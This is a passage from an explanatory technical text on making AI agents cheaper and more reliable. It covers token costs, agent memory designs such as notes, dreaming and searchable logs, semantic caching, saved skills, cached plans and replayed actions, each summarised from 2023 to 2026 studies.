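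The agents were poor at forecasting their own token use. When Bai and colleagues asked models to estimate it before starting a task, the estimates were systematically too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use. The cost of a previous run is a better guide. Smékal predicted a task's cost under 32 combinations of prompt and thinking effort from one trial run at another setting, which cost 11 cents on average. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% for a prediction based only on other tasks.

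Sometimes the price of a task changes while the work stays the same. According to Google Cloud, a promotional discount on Gemini 4 Carbon ran through Monday, 30 November 2026. The same tokens will cost twice as much the following Monday.

### How re-reading adds up in long tasks

The quadratic term in the formula matters most for agents that repeat a cycle many times within one task. Jabbarvaziri (2026), in *Remember, Don't Re-read*, tested this on "autoresearch", a pattern from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a model changes some code, runs an experiment, looks at the score and tries again. One version, which Jabbarvaziri calls stateless, built a new prompt for every step with the complete history of earlier attempts. The stateful version kept the history in the harness and gave the model a short summary (the best result, the last five attempts and some notes on strategy) along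 with at most 20 recent messages.

Both versions used Claude Haiku 4.5, and each result is an average over three trials. In the first task, the agent had 15 steps to tune the settings of a program that classifies types of forest. In the second, it had 40 steps to speed up a deliberately slow Python function.

| | Full history each time | Short summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning: tokens | 24,465 | 2,492 |
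| Tuning: accuracy score (F1) | 0.764 | 0.779 |
| Tuning: time | 116 s | 373 s |
| Speeding up code: tokens | 1,275,309 | 626,702 |
| Speeding up code: speed-up achieved | 1.87× | 1.91× |

The differences in quality are within the noise. The token savings are large, and larger in the first task, where each attempt left only about 200 tokens of history. In the second task, the summary had to include all of the best code so far, about 1,500 tokens, at every step. The summary version was over three times slower at tuning, which Jabbarvaziri attributes to the overhead of a many-turn conversation.

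Neither version is stateless in the sense used here, since both models see earlier results. The experiment measures how many tokens an agent uses to re-read its history and provides little evidence about the effect of forgetting it. It also counts tokens rather than dollars after caching, and caching could make the summary version more expensive, at least on tasks whose whole history fits in the context window. In the code task, the full history only grew at the end, so a provider could cache nearly all of it. At Anthropic's standard rates, its 1.25 million input tokens would then cost roughly as much as 200,000 ordinary ones. The summary version used 600,000 input tokens, but once its 20-message window filled up, dropping the oldest messages changed the start of the prompt at every step and left little to reuse. OpenAI warns that summarising or truncating a conversation can reset the cache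 in this way.

### Rebuilding what a reset erased

May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, come closer to measuring the effect of losing stored information. Their agents act by writing Python code, which a program called the runtime executes. A persistent runtime keeps the agent's variables between actions, while a stateless one deletes them after every action but preserves progress in the task. In a stateless runtime, an agent that stored a table of results in a variable must read the values from the transcript, if it printed them, or collect them again.

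The main task is a packing puzzle. The agent is given 40 to 65 items and has to choose the most valuable set within a weight limit. It can learn the items' weight, value and class only by inspecting them one at a time. Only four of the 26 classes are allowed, and the agent finds out which by trying to take items. The task is solvable under both runtimes, but the agent has to keep a working record of perhaps 50 inspections.

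The researchers first had a capable model, Gemini 3 Flash, solve the same puzzles under each runtime, and kept 1,000 puzzles for which both solutions passed their quality checks. The solutions averaged 4,600 tokens and 4.3 turns with persistent variables, and 10,700 tokens and 6.1 turns without them. The transcripts without persistent variables were 2.3 times as long because the agent had to print its results and rebuild them, though some of the gap may come from the prompts, since the instructions also differed between the two runtimes. The difference in billed input would be larger, because the model re-reads the transcript so far on each turn.

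In the second stage, May and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the persistent solutions and another on the stateless ones, then tested both copies under both runtimes on 25 new puzzles. They also varied how many tool calls a single action could make before the runtime cut it off. Scores are shares of the best possible value, and token counts are averages per puzzle.

| Trained with variables | Tested with variables | Up to 80 calls per action | Up to 25 calls per action |
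|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.77, 37,000 tokens | 0.66, 113,000 tokens |
| Kept | Wiped | 0.61, 162,000 tokens | 0.07, 498,000 tokens |
| Wiped | Kept | 0.23, 128,000 tokens | 0.12, 288,000 tokens |
| Wiped | Wiped | 0.51, 146,000 tokens | 0.26, 172,000 tokens |

In the second row, an agent that has learned to rely on its variables loses them. With a limit of 80 calls, it could inspect all the items again in one action, so it still scored fairly well, but it used 4.4 times as many tokens. With a limit of 25, the runtime stopped the inspection partway and erased the partial record, so the agent started again from the top of the list. It made 681 inspections per puzzle but covered only about 26 different items, and it ran out of turns in 23 of the 25 puzzles.

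The experiment used a small model on an artificial puzzle, and the collapse appeared only when the limit interrupted the agent in the middle of its work. The researchers detected no comparable drop when they tightened the limit in two other tasks. The pattern did recur when they repeated the puzzle experiment with two other small models, from Mistral and Meta.

May and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by keeping the variables whenever the limit interrupted an action. This eliminated the errors about missing variables but recovered only 17% of the lost quality. When the agent was told which variables had survived, it started over after 31% of interruptions instead of 86%, but its score still did not improve. The agent had not learned how to resume interrupted work, even when it was told what information was available.

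## How can an agent keep notes and lessons between tasks?

An agent can keep lessons between tasks if its harness saves text after one run, such as a few notes about a retailer's database, and adds it to the prompt of a later run. Memory systems differ in who writes the text, whether anything checks it afterwards, and how it gets into the later prompt.

In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) borrows three steps from research on human memory: encoding, consolidating and retrieving an experience. Text memory needs a fourth step, in which the harness determines where a retrieved note goes in the prompt and how much room it gets.

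### Writing

An agent can write its own notes by making a tool call during a task. The relevant facts are already in its context window, but each note requires an extra call, and the user has to wait for it. Alternatively, the harness can give the transcript to a separate model, which picks out what to keep. This can happen in the background, and if it happens after the run, the transcript also shows how the run ended. Kumar says that Claude, Codex and Letta's agents combine the two methods, making small updates during the work and leaving the longer clean-up for idle time.

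Either way, the writer has to guess what will matter later. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes this as the central difficulty for Claude. On the first Monday, the retailer's agent has no reason to write a note about units until its first draft gives the average gadget a price of 4,999.

Saving the whole transcript lets an agent wait to decide which parts are useful. But the transcript of the twelve-call report is about 34,000 tokens long, and its three useful lines total under a hundred. A distilled note takes few tokens to read but leaves out whatever the writer thought unimportant, such as the exact query that worked. *Storage Is Not Memory* (Adler and Zehavi, 2026) objects to distilling at this stage, because a later search can't recover what the system threw away before anyone knew the question.

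Distilled notes also differ in how general they are. The note "Electronics prices are in cents" saves several calls, but only on this database. The note "Compare an average with a few raw values before reporting it" applies to any database and might prevent a mistake, but the agent would still have to discover that electronics prices are in cents.

### Consolidating

After ten Mondays, the retailer's memory might contain six differently worded notes about cents and a seventh that wrongly specifies dollars. Consolidation is a separate pass over the notes and any old transcripts the system has kept. It can merge the six notes and use the transcripts to identify the error in the seventh. Researchers at Letta and Berkeley introduced the term "sleep-time compute" for using an agent's idle time in this way, and Anthropic calls the process dreaming.

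Some systems only add entries. Others edit entries one at a time or have a model rewrite the whole memory. Rewriting keeps the memory short, but each rewrite can drop or garble something. In one experiment in *Useful memories become faulty*, an agent with a memory built from 8 examples scored 0.64 on a simulated shopping task. With a memory built from 128 examples, it scored 0.20, no better than with no memory.

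### Retrieving

If the memory is small, the harness can load all of it. For a larger one, a common method is to search by similarity. A separate model turns each note, and the new task, into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then compares the task's vector q with each note's vector m:

similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is close to 1 when they point the same way. The system gives the agent the k closest notes. Plain keyword search is an alternative that works well for exact names like g2_reviews, which a similarity search can miss.

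When the harness searches memory, it normally does so once, before the agent starts. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes agent software that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a test but selected only six memory entries before seeing each task. The right rule reached the agent on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. An agent that searches for itself can try again with different words, but it needs extra calls and has to suspect that there is something to find. A short index loaded at the start of every session, like the one in Claude Code, lists what the memory contains, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether there is something to find.

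### Inserting

A model may not use the right note even when it is in the prompt. Zhang (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, tested agents on questions they could answer only by applying a remembered rule that the question didn't mention. With one type of memory, the search found the rule, but the model often didn't apply it. Displaying the rule more prominently largely fixed this.

Notes are harder to keep prominent as they accumulate. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that the model follows instruction files less closely the longer they get. A wrong note also does more damage in a file that the harness automatically loads in every session than in one the agent rarely opens.

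### Two designs from 2023

MemGPT, by Packer and colleagues at Berkeley, manages the context window as an operating system manages fast memory, refilling a small space from a large disk. The prompt contains the most recent messages and a block of notes that the model can edit. Outside the prompt are an archive and a searchable history of all messages, the latter described in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026). The model moves text in and out with tool calls. When the prompt is nearly full, the harness warns the model, which can then save what it needs before a summary replaces the older messages. MemGPT's creators later founded Letta.

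In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent attempts a task and gets a signal that it failed, for example from a software test. A model then writes a short reflection explaining what went wrong, and the harness adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. The memory usually holds one to three of these reflections. They carry over only to further attempts at the same problem, so the agent starts each new problem with an empty memory. Later designs also recorded lessons in ordinary language, but were meant to make them useful for other tasks.

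### Facts, playbooks and concepts

Mem0 stores facts from conversations. As Kumar describes it, the harness sends each new turn to an extraction model, which breaks it into short standalone facts. The system turns the facts into vectors and stores them without the original wording. When the user asks something, the harness looks up the closest facts and adds them to the prompt. In the original 2025 design, a model also compared each new fact with similar stored ones and decided whether to add it, update an old one, delete one or do nothing. The version Kumar describes makes a single call that only adds facts. Mem0 works well for storing a preference, such as the retailer's manager mentioning that the report should be in dollars. It is less suited to procedures, because a list of separate facts doesn't preserve the order of the steps.

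ACE, short for *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), instead maintains a growing playbook of strategies, warnings and facts about tools. One model role attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into small additions or changes to the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or hurt. Ordinary software, not a model, merges the changes into the playbook, and a similarity check removes duplicates.

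ACE makes small edits because a model that rewrites its entire memory at each step can lose most of it. In one test, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens after 60 steps, and then a single rewrite cut it to 122 tokens. The agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached with no accumulated notes. Small edits avoid this, but the playbook keeps getting longer, and the model has to read it on every call.

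Google's ReasoningBank (2025) stores strategies as separate items, each with a title, a one-line description and a few sentences of advice. After each run, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded. It extracts strategies that worked from successes and warnings from failures, and the system adds both to the memory without consolidating them. For a new task, the system retrieves items by similarity. In tests on web tasks, retrieving one past experience worked better than retrieving several. Because the model judges its own runs, it can learn from failures it mistakes for successes, as the self-judging models did in Kongsilp's experiments. However, people can read a text memory and delete wrong strategies.

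*ArcMemo* (2025) is designed to store more general lessons. It uses ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. No two puzzles have quite the same rule, so a stored solution is of little use. ArcMemo instead extracts concepts that could be parts of many solutions, such as reflecting a shape or recolouring the largest object. One version writes them as loose advice about what to try in a given situation. The other, ArcMemo-PS, gives each concept parameters, like a function in a program, so the model can combine several of them. ArcMemo-PS scored better than comparable methods, and updating the memory as the agent worked helped further when it had several attempts. Choosing a subset of concepts for each puzzle was crucial because the growing memory would otherwise have become too large for the context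 window.

ACE would probably be the best of these for the retailer, because the report depends on quirks of one database, and a short playbook could record them all. A general concept such as "units may differ between tables" would prevent the mistake about cents, but the agent would still have to look through every table.

### Plain files

The simplest design gives the agent a folder and the commands to use it. Anthropic's *Memory tool* works like this:

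1. The harness includes an instruction to look at the memory folder before doing anything else.
2. The model requests a listing of the folder. The developer's own program, which controls where the files are, returns their names and sizes.
3. The model opens the files that look relevant.
4. As it works, it records its progress and what it has learned by creating, editing, renaming or deleting files.

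The built-in instruction also tells the model to assume that its context window could be reset at any time, so it has a reason to save notes before the run ends. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the agent set up a progress log and a feature checklist in the first session. In later sessions, the agent should start by reading both, and should mark a feature as complete only after testing it end to end. Anthropic also advises developers to limit file sizes and delete files that have not been opened for a long time.

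When Anthropic launched the memory tool in September 2025, its announcement, *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, reported an internal test on multi-step search tasks. Clearing old tool results from the context window improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and combining this with the memory tool improved it by 39%. The memory tool therefore improved performance by about 8% over clearing alone. The test measured long tasks, so it gives little indication of how much notes help when a task returns a week later.

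Files are easy for people to check and correct. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a hosted version in which several agents can share a store, some with read-only access. A log records which agent and session made each change. If the retailer's agent wrongly noted that prices were in dollars, an employee could trace the note to its session and fix the line.

### Anthropic's tests of its own memory system

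*The components of agent memory*, which Anthropic published on 6 November 2026, examines this kind of memory in a series of experiments. It defines memory as knowledge that an agent gains from experience and keeps between sessions, which excludes changes to weights, learning within one conversation, and compaction. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results because it offers dreaming as a scheduled process in its Managed Agents product, which it launched as a research preview in May 2026, according to its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

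*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박정환, 2026) lists the system's four layers in a table. The lowest layer holds raw transcripts. Above it are notes that the agent chose to write, then organised forms such as a wiki, and finally a short text that the harness loads into every session. The upper layers can be brief because they point to details in the lower ones. Dreaming works on all four layers by correcting notes against the transcripts, linking pages and selecting what belongs at the top.

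**Answering questions about a database.** One experiment used the database task from Continual Learning Bench, the source of the retailer's awkward tables. Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer it received the correct solution and could write notes. Every question started a new session, with only the memory folder carried over. 박정환 gives the average scores:

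| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |

The older Claude Opus 5 scored lower without memory, at 0.564, but reached about the same level with it, so it gained more. A better model may gain less from notes because it makes fewer mistakes without them.

*会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how the notes differed between models. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why its answers had been wrong. Opus 4.7 kept one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 usually recorded a rule, how it knew the rule was right, the answers to earlier questions, and warnings about traps. These agents were given the right answer after every question, whereas the retailer's agent would get it only if somebody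 checked the report.

Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 only needed to be told that a memory folder was available. When specific rules were added one at a time, a rule to record only failures removed most of the gain from memory for both models. That is plausible for a database task, where successful queries are also worth keeping.

Older models needed more direction to use their notes. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read the notes first and then test its guesses nearly doubled its score, according to 机器之心. Lorica reports that more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641, which is probably the same result. A memory system can therefore perform poorly because the agent never opens its notes.

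In Pokémon Red, the player explores a large map, catches and trains creatures, and earns badges by beating gym leaders. Anthropic compared the memory folders of two models after about 10,000 steps of play. Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. The much newer Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a main file called global.md, and had won four badges.

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. The files went out of date as the game changed, and it spent more and more of its time on them. Near step 10,000, it started a fourth main memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no moves in the game.

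Fable 5 saved plans, routes and tested rules in its notes, and left out anything the screen already showed, such as how much money it had. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded at once. It then wrote down a rule to change the timing after more than three failures.

Fable 5 is better than Sonnet 3.7 at most things, so the number of files alone can't explain the difference in badges. To isolate the effect of the notes, the same model would have to play with each style. The 17 wasted steps are stronger evidence, because the agent spent them maintaining its memory instead of playing.

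**Correcting a wrong note.** The same game provided a test of dreaming. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system, from its west entrance to its east exit. Near the entrance, a one-way ledge drops the player back onto the earlier road. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, where players heal their creatures, as a landmark, but wrongly noted that it was on the east side of the mountain. When Claude left the building, it therefore concluded that it had crossed and recorded Mt. Moon as done. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so it decided that it had just walked too far west.

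The researchers then ran dreaming on the folder containing the wrong note. Claude compared the notes with the transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected version, it went back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City on the other side. In the run with the original note, it fell back three times, wrote that it should stop before it looped again, retreated to an earlier town to heal, and never reached Cerulean City.

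This is one error in one game, so it doesn't establish how often dreaming catches mistakes. The correction depended on the transcript, which still contained the evidence of where the building was. A system that had kept only its notes would have had nothing to check them against.

Other tests compared having Claude organise a large collection of documents in advance with having it simply search them. The largest used about 350,000 internal files, some 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic bought in May. Over 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents read files and built a wiki of linked pages, checking claims against the originals and merging duplicates. The researchers then scored answers to 25 questions by the share of grading criteria they met.

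| What the agent could use | Share of criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search only | 53% |
| Search and the finished wiki | 61% |

The wiki did worse than search when used alone, but it helped when used alongside search, and the combination also saved around 20,000 tokens per question. The combination's eight-point lead was measured on only 25 questions.

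The wiki helped most where an answer depended on several documents. Another test used files on company mergers from LAB, a benchmark of legal work from the company Harvey. More than half of the 24 questions required information from several files, and many required judgment or arithmetic. The agent met 87% of the criteria with the wiki and 73% with search only. On a separate LAB task, where a search could often find each required fact in a single file, the wiki made no clear difference. In another case, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes, which was longer than the originals.

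Consolidation also went wrong when several agents did it together. In a simulated acquisition, they wrote contract terms into one shared table and overwrote each other's entries. The resulting brief covered 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic had Claude study these failures, revise the instructions and rebuild the wiki with one page per contract, each written by a single agent and quoting the terms word for word. The new version covered all 57, according to Lorica. But the instructions had been revised because some of these same facts were missing, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well they would work on other contracts.

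### Searching the raw log instead

On 2 December 2026, less than a month after Anthropic's article, a post by Kumar on the blog of Hatchery, a developer platform company, argued against preparing notes in advance. Its title refers to Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods such as search and learning outperform systems built on human knowledge. Hatchery gave an agent its complete event log and let it run searches and database queries on it. Kumar reports that this approach matches or beats specialised memory systems on all major memory benchmarks, and that it works better with more capable models. For strong models, dreaming added no gain over searching the logs.

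Kumar's explanation is that notes compress an experience before anyone knows which part will matter, whereas an agent that searches a log can compress it after reading the question. Suppose the retailer's manager asks in June why a report in March left out refurbished gadgets. A note about cents would not answer this, but the March log would contain the query and the agent's reason for writing it that way.

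Academic work from the autumn of 2026 supports part of this argument. The usual baseline is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which searches a collection of text by similarity and gives the best matches to the model. He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, compared 11 memory systems with a simple version of RAG on three benchmarks, using three models. The memory systems scored lower in 90 of 99 results and usually cost far more. He and colleagues split the difference into two parts:

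net value of memory = benefit − tax

The benefit is the share of questions that only the memory system gets right, and the tax is the share that only plain search gets right. Both can be large at once, because the same rewriting can connect two facts for one question and lose a detail that another question needs.

Luo (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, found that search over raw conversations ranked first in six of seven comparisons, beating the best of the more complex systems by 0.13 to 5.53 points. Luo also ruled out poor search as the cause by giving the model complete access to the processed memories. The model still did worse than with the original text, so the systems must have lost information when they wrote the memories.

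Yang and colleagues tested an even simpler method, a plain-text log that the agent searches for patterns of characters. They trained a model with 9 billion weights to use the log. The model scored 95–97% on a test of recall from long streams of text, while methods that discard information scored at most 21%. The agent still summarised its recent work, but could return to the log for details missing from the summary.

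These studies mostly test whether a system can retrieve a fact. Zhang argues that this is the wrong test for an agent that has to act. On standard recall benchmarks, a minimal memory that kept short notes on each stretch of conversation did about as well as the best complex systems. On Zhang's 100 test scenarios, no design was best throughout. Memories made of separate facts did better when the agent had to apply a rule. Summaries of longer passages did better when it had to continue a pattern from examples, because splitting the examples into facts destroyed their form.

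Raw logs don't help every agent. In *Agentics* (2026), the blogger theahura reports that searching old transcripts didn't help coding agents that had other sources of context. Mining the transcripts automatically to improve the agents' context didn't help much either, unless a person was involved. These findings go against theahura's own interest, since theahura's company had built a product around the idea. Old transcripts probably add little because a software project already contains the results of earlier work in its code and documentation. The retailer's agent would be in a similar position if it had saved its final query in the working folder.

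Anthropic's and Hatchery's findings conflict less than they seem to. The database experiment compared notes with no memory, and the Pokémon test compared a correct note with a wrong one. Neither tested an agent that could search the raw logs. The wiki tests did compare consolidation with search, but on company documents rather than an agent's own past, and consolidation helped mainly on questions that drew on many files. Kumar, too, recommends building organised views on top of a permanent log. Both companies would keep the transcripts, but they disagree over whether it is worth using a model to organise them before anyone asks a question.

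For a weekly report, the amount of searching matters as much as its accuracy. At 34,000 tokens a week, the retailer's logs would reach about 1.8 million tokens in a year. An agent with a good search could find last week's query in a call or two, but it would have to repeat the search every Monday. A three-line note would already be in the prompt, though writing and checking it also takes work.

A fair test would give the same model the same returning tasks under four conditions: no memory, searchable logs, consolidated notes, and notes with the logs behind them. It would count the tokens used for writing and consolidation, score the finished work rather than how well the model recalls facts, and run long enough for some notes to go out of date. Because both companies have products to promote, the result would be more credible if an outside group ran the test. The choice of model also matters,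 because Kumar's claim is about strong models, while He and colleagues used two small open models and a GPT-5.6 model on a low effort setting. Their results therefore can't show whether the best models of late 2026 still benefit from notes.

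## How can an agent reuse a plan or program instead of reasoning again?

A note about cents saves the retailer's agent some searching, but on the second Monday the model still has to read the note, plan the report, write the query and build the page. The agent could save more work by storing something it can reuse directly, such as the finished answer, a procedure, a recording of its actions or a program.

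### Reusing a stored answer

A semantic cache stores past requests with their answers and returns a stored answer when a new request is similar enough. The model then doesn't run at all, whereas prompt caching only saves it from processing the same text again. A semantic cache measures similarity by comparing vectors, as a memory search does. GPTCache, an early example, returns the stored answer whenever the similarity exceeds a fixed threshold, according to *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026).

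High similarity doesn't guarantee a right answer. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) imagines a cache that holds "the Matterhorn" as the tallest mountain in the Alps. The next person to ask gets a perfect match and a wrong answer, since the tallest is Mont Blanc. A correct stored answer can also be wrong for a slightly different request. Adding "from verified buyers only" to a question about prices changes the answer but barely moves the vector. Let k be the stored request, E the function that produces the vectors, q⁺ a new request that the stored answer fits, and q⁻ one that it doesn't fit. If

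cos(E(k), E(q⁻)) ≥ cos(E(k), E(q⁺))

then every threshold low enough to accept q⁺ also accepts q⁻, and no choice of threshold can separate them.

Such pairs are common. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) reports that a loose fixed threshold gave wrong answers to 11–34% of requests, although a human check suggested that errors in the benchmarks' labels inflate those figures. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports that about 10% of cache hits on pairs of Quora questions were wrong at a threshold of 0.70. A second matching model and a much stricter threshold cut this to 3%, but the cache then found only about a fifth of the answers it could have reused.

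Newer systems try to catch the bad matches. vCache lets the operator set an acceptable error rate and learns separately for each stored entry when to reuse it. Xin and Abouelseoud have a small model check borderline matches before the cache returns them. With a perfect checker, the cache could answer an additional 20–28% of all requests at the same error rate, so real checkers can add at most that much. In *TweakLLM*, a small model rewrites the stored answer to fit the new request.

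None of this would help the retailer, because each Monday's request is identical and the cache would return last week's numbers. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lets a cache reuse an answer drawn from web pages only if the requests are similar and the estimated chance that a source page has changed is below a limit. The retailer's database changes every week, so a cache with this rule would never reuse the report.

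An analytics agent can still reuse intermediate results that depend less on the latest data. At one step of the system in *SemanticALLI* (2026), caching such results avoided about 79% of the model calls, partly because the system kept filling in the same templates. These results can also go out of date, for example when the conventions for a dashboard change. But the method for making a report usually stays valid longer than the figures in it, so the retailer's agent would do better to save the method.

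### Following a saved skill

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task. The instructions cover when to use the skill, the steps to follow and the background knowledge needed, and the folder may also include scripts. Voyager, a 2023 agent that explored Minecraft, built an early skill library. It wrote small programs for tasks such as crafting a tool, kept the ones that worked, and retrieved them when a similar task came up. Agent Workflow Memory, from 2024, extracted common routines from successful web-browsing runs and gave them to the agent as text. According to *Agentic Compilation* (2026), these routines reduce exploration, but the model still has to process every step.

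*Memento-Skills* adds a procedure for improving the skills:

1. The retrieval model picks the skill most likely to succeed on the new task. If none fits, the agent can write one.
2. The language model reads the skill and works through the task.
3. A judge, which is also a language model, compares the result with a reference answer.
4. If the result is right, the skill's recorded success rate goes up. If it is wrong, a model reads the transcript, picks the skill most responsible for the error and rewrites the relevant files. A skill that keeps failing leads to a new one with a different approach.
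5. The system invents a test case and runs the revised skill on it. If the judge rejects the result, the system restores the old version.

The experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash and two sets of questions. GAIA has practical questions that require web searches and other tools, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level academic questions. The system built its skills on some of the questions and then answered others. For comparison, the same system ran without creating or rewriting any skills.

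| Test questions | Without skill improvement | With skill improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (65 questions) | 52.3% | 66.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (342 questions) | 17.9% | 38.7% |

The GAIA gain amounts to about nine questions. Most of the skills learned from the GAIA training questions were never used in the test, because no test question was similar enough. The system's test score of 66.0% is also close to the 65.1% it scored on its first attempts at the training questions, so the learned skills may have added little. Humanity's Last Exam is divided into subjects, and a skill learned from one biology question often helped with another. This makes the larger gain there more credible, though comparing the system with an outside baseline would be a better test than comparing it with a weakened version of itself.

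The method also needs reference answers for its judge. The retailer has none, since nobody knows the right averages until somebody computes them.

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents write skills for themselves. It has 100 cases across 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms or analysing financial data. Six models each wrote skills by four methods, and the same agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tried to solve the cases with each set of skills. The figures for agent-written skills are averages over the six models.

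| Source of the skill | Cases solved | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 10.2% | 727,000 |
| Agent, in a single pass | 30.4% | 461,000 |
| Agent, after reviewing its own attempt | 31.1% | 390,000 |
| Agent, with hints from a teacher | 27.5% | 528,000 |
| Agent, with Anthropic's skill-writing procedure | 27.3% | 406,000 |
| Human | 74.5% | 590,000 |

Agents used the fewest tokens per case with agent-written skills, but most of those attempts failed. Dividing tokens by the share of cases solved gives about 0.8 million tokens per solved case with human-written skills, 1.3 million with the best agent-written ones and 7 million without skills.

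The benchmark exaggerates the advantage of human-written skills, because Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent usually failed without a skill and could solve with a human-written one. Still, *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found a similar gap on the same benchmark with complete agent products. Claude Code solved 33% of cases without skills, 37% with skills it had written and 63% with human-written skills. The figures for Codex were 39%, 40% and 68%.

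The agents' skills covered around 40% of the key points that a judge had identified for each task, compared with 93% for the human skills. Repeated self-review didn't fix the gaps. In an experiment on office tasks, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply, because the agent was rearranging the same content without learning anything new. With a teacher who had access to the human skill, accuracy kept rising for four rounds. The self-review result matches Kongsilp's finding that models trained on their own judgments improved and then got worse.

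At least 98.9% of the agent-written skills contained only prose, so the agents rarely saved code that could have done part of the job. A third of the human-written skills included scripts.

### Filling in a cached plan

With a skill, the large model still makes every decision. In *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025), a smaller model takes over the planning when an old plan fits. The paper's basic agent has a planner, which decides what to do next, and a small local model, which carries out each step on the data. The planner accounts for most of the cost.

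When a request arrives, a cheap model reduces it to a keyword, such as "mean calculation" for "Compute the average of all numbers listed in an external document". The system then looks for an exact match in its cache. If it finds one, a small model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights) adapts the stored plan to the new company, year or document. If it doesn't, GPT-4o plans from scratch. After a successful run, software strips the reasoning from the transcript, and a cheap model removes names and numbers to leave a template for next time. Matching on keywords led to fewer mistakes than comparing whole requests, where details such as a company's name can outweigh the kind of task.

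Averaged over the benchmarks, the cache cut costs by 50.31% and kept 96.61% of the accuracy of always using the large planner. The reported 27.28% reduction in running time comes from a single set of 100 financial questions, 46 of which found a stored plan. Zhang and colleagues also tried looser matching on these questions:

| Keyword match required | Requests that reused a plan | Total cost | Accuracy |
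|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Over 80% similar | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Over 60% similar | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

With room for just one plan, the cache almost never found a match, and the run cost $3.97 with 92% accuracy. So reuse lowered accuracy by about six points on these questions, even though Zhang and colleagues report similar accuracy for requests with and without a reused plan. Giving the small planner the whole old transcript instead of a template lowered accuracy further, to 72%, at a cost of $1.99. A raw transcript seems to guide a weak model poorly, even though strong models may do well by searching raw logs.

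How often a stored plan fits depends on the work. *AgenticCache* (2026) reports that agents in simulated environments found a stored next step 39–46% of the time on varied cooking tasks and at least 73% on a more regular set of household tasks. The retailer's report would match a stored plan every Monday. Its template might be to list the tables, filter for verified buyers and average the prices. But the step that removes names and numbers could also remove g2_reviews and the division by a hundred, the details worth keeping. A small model would then have to rediscover them, and might be more likely than the large one to miss that the prices are in cents.

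### Replaying recorded actions

An agent can also repeat its old actions without a planner. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) proposes a system that records each action and the state of the environment around it, such as the button the agent clicked and a simplified layout of the page. The system later replays a suitable recording.

*Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to scheduled tasks. In its example, an agent checks the weather in Beijing and adds it to a log file. The first time, a model does the task while the system records its tool calls. The system then replaces the parts that change, such as the date and the weather report, with placeholders. From then on, software fills in the current values and repeats the calls without the model. This took 0.90 seconds on average, compared with 7.82 seconds for the model.

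Wang and colleagues also report cutting monthly token use by 93% to 99.98%, but they appear to have calculated this rather than measured it, because every monthly total without replay is an exact multiple of 500 tokens per run. Their claim of 99% success is weaker because, before saving a recording, the system checks that it contains no error messages and that it wrote a file, among other things, but not that the content was right. All 100 replays made the same calls in the same order, but this would also happen with a recording of a mistake.

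Suppose a fresh run of the retailer's report is right with probability p, and a recording of a correct run stays correct. Over K weeks, the chance that every report is right is

p^K with a fresh run each week, and p with replay.

With p = 0.9 and 52 weeks, the chance that every report is correct is 0.4% for fresh runs and 90% for replay. The average number of wrong reports is the same for both, about five (52 × 0.1). Fresh runs spread those errors over the year, whereas replay gets either no reports wrong or all 52. Checking one recording carefully is therefore about as useful as checking a year of fresh reports.

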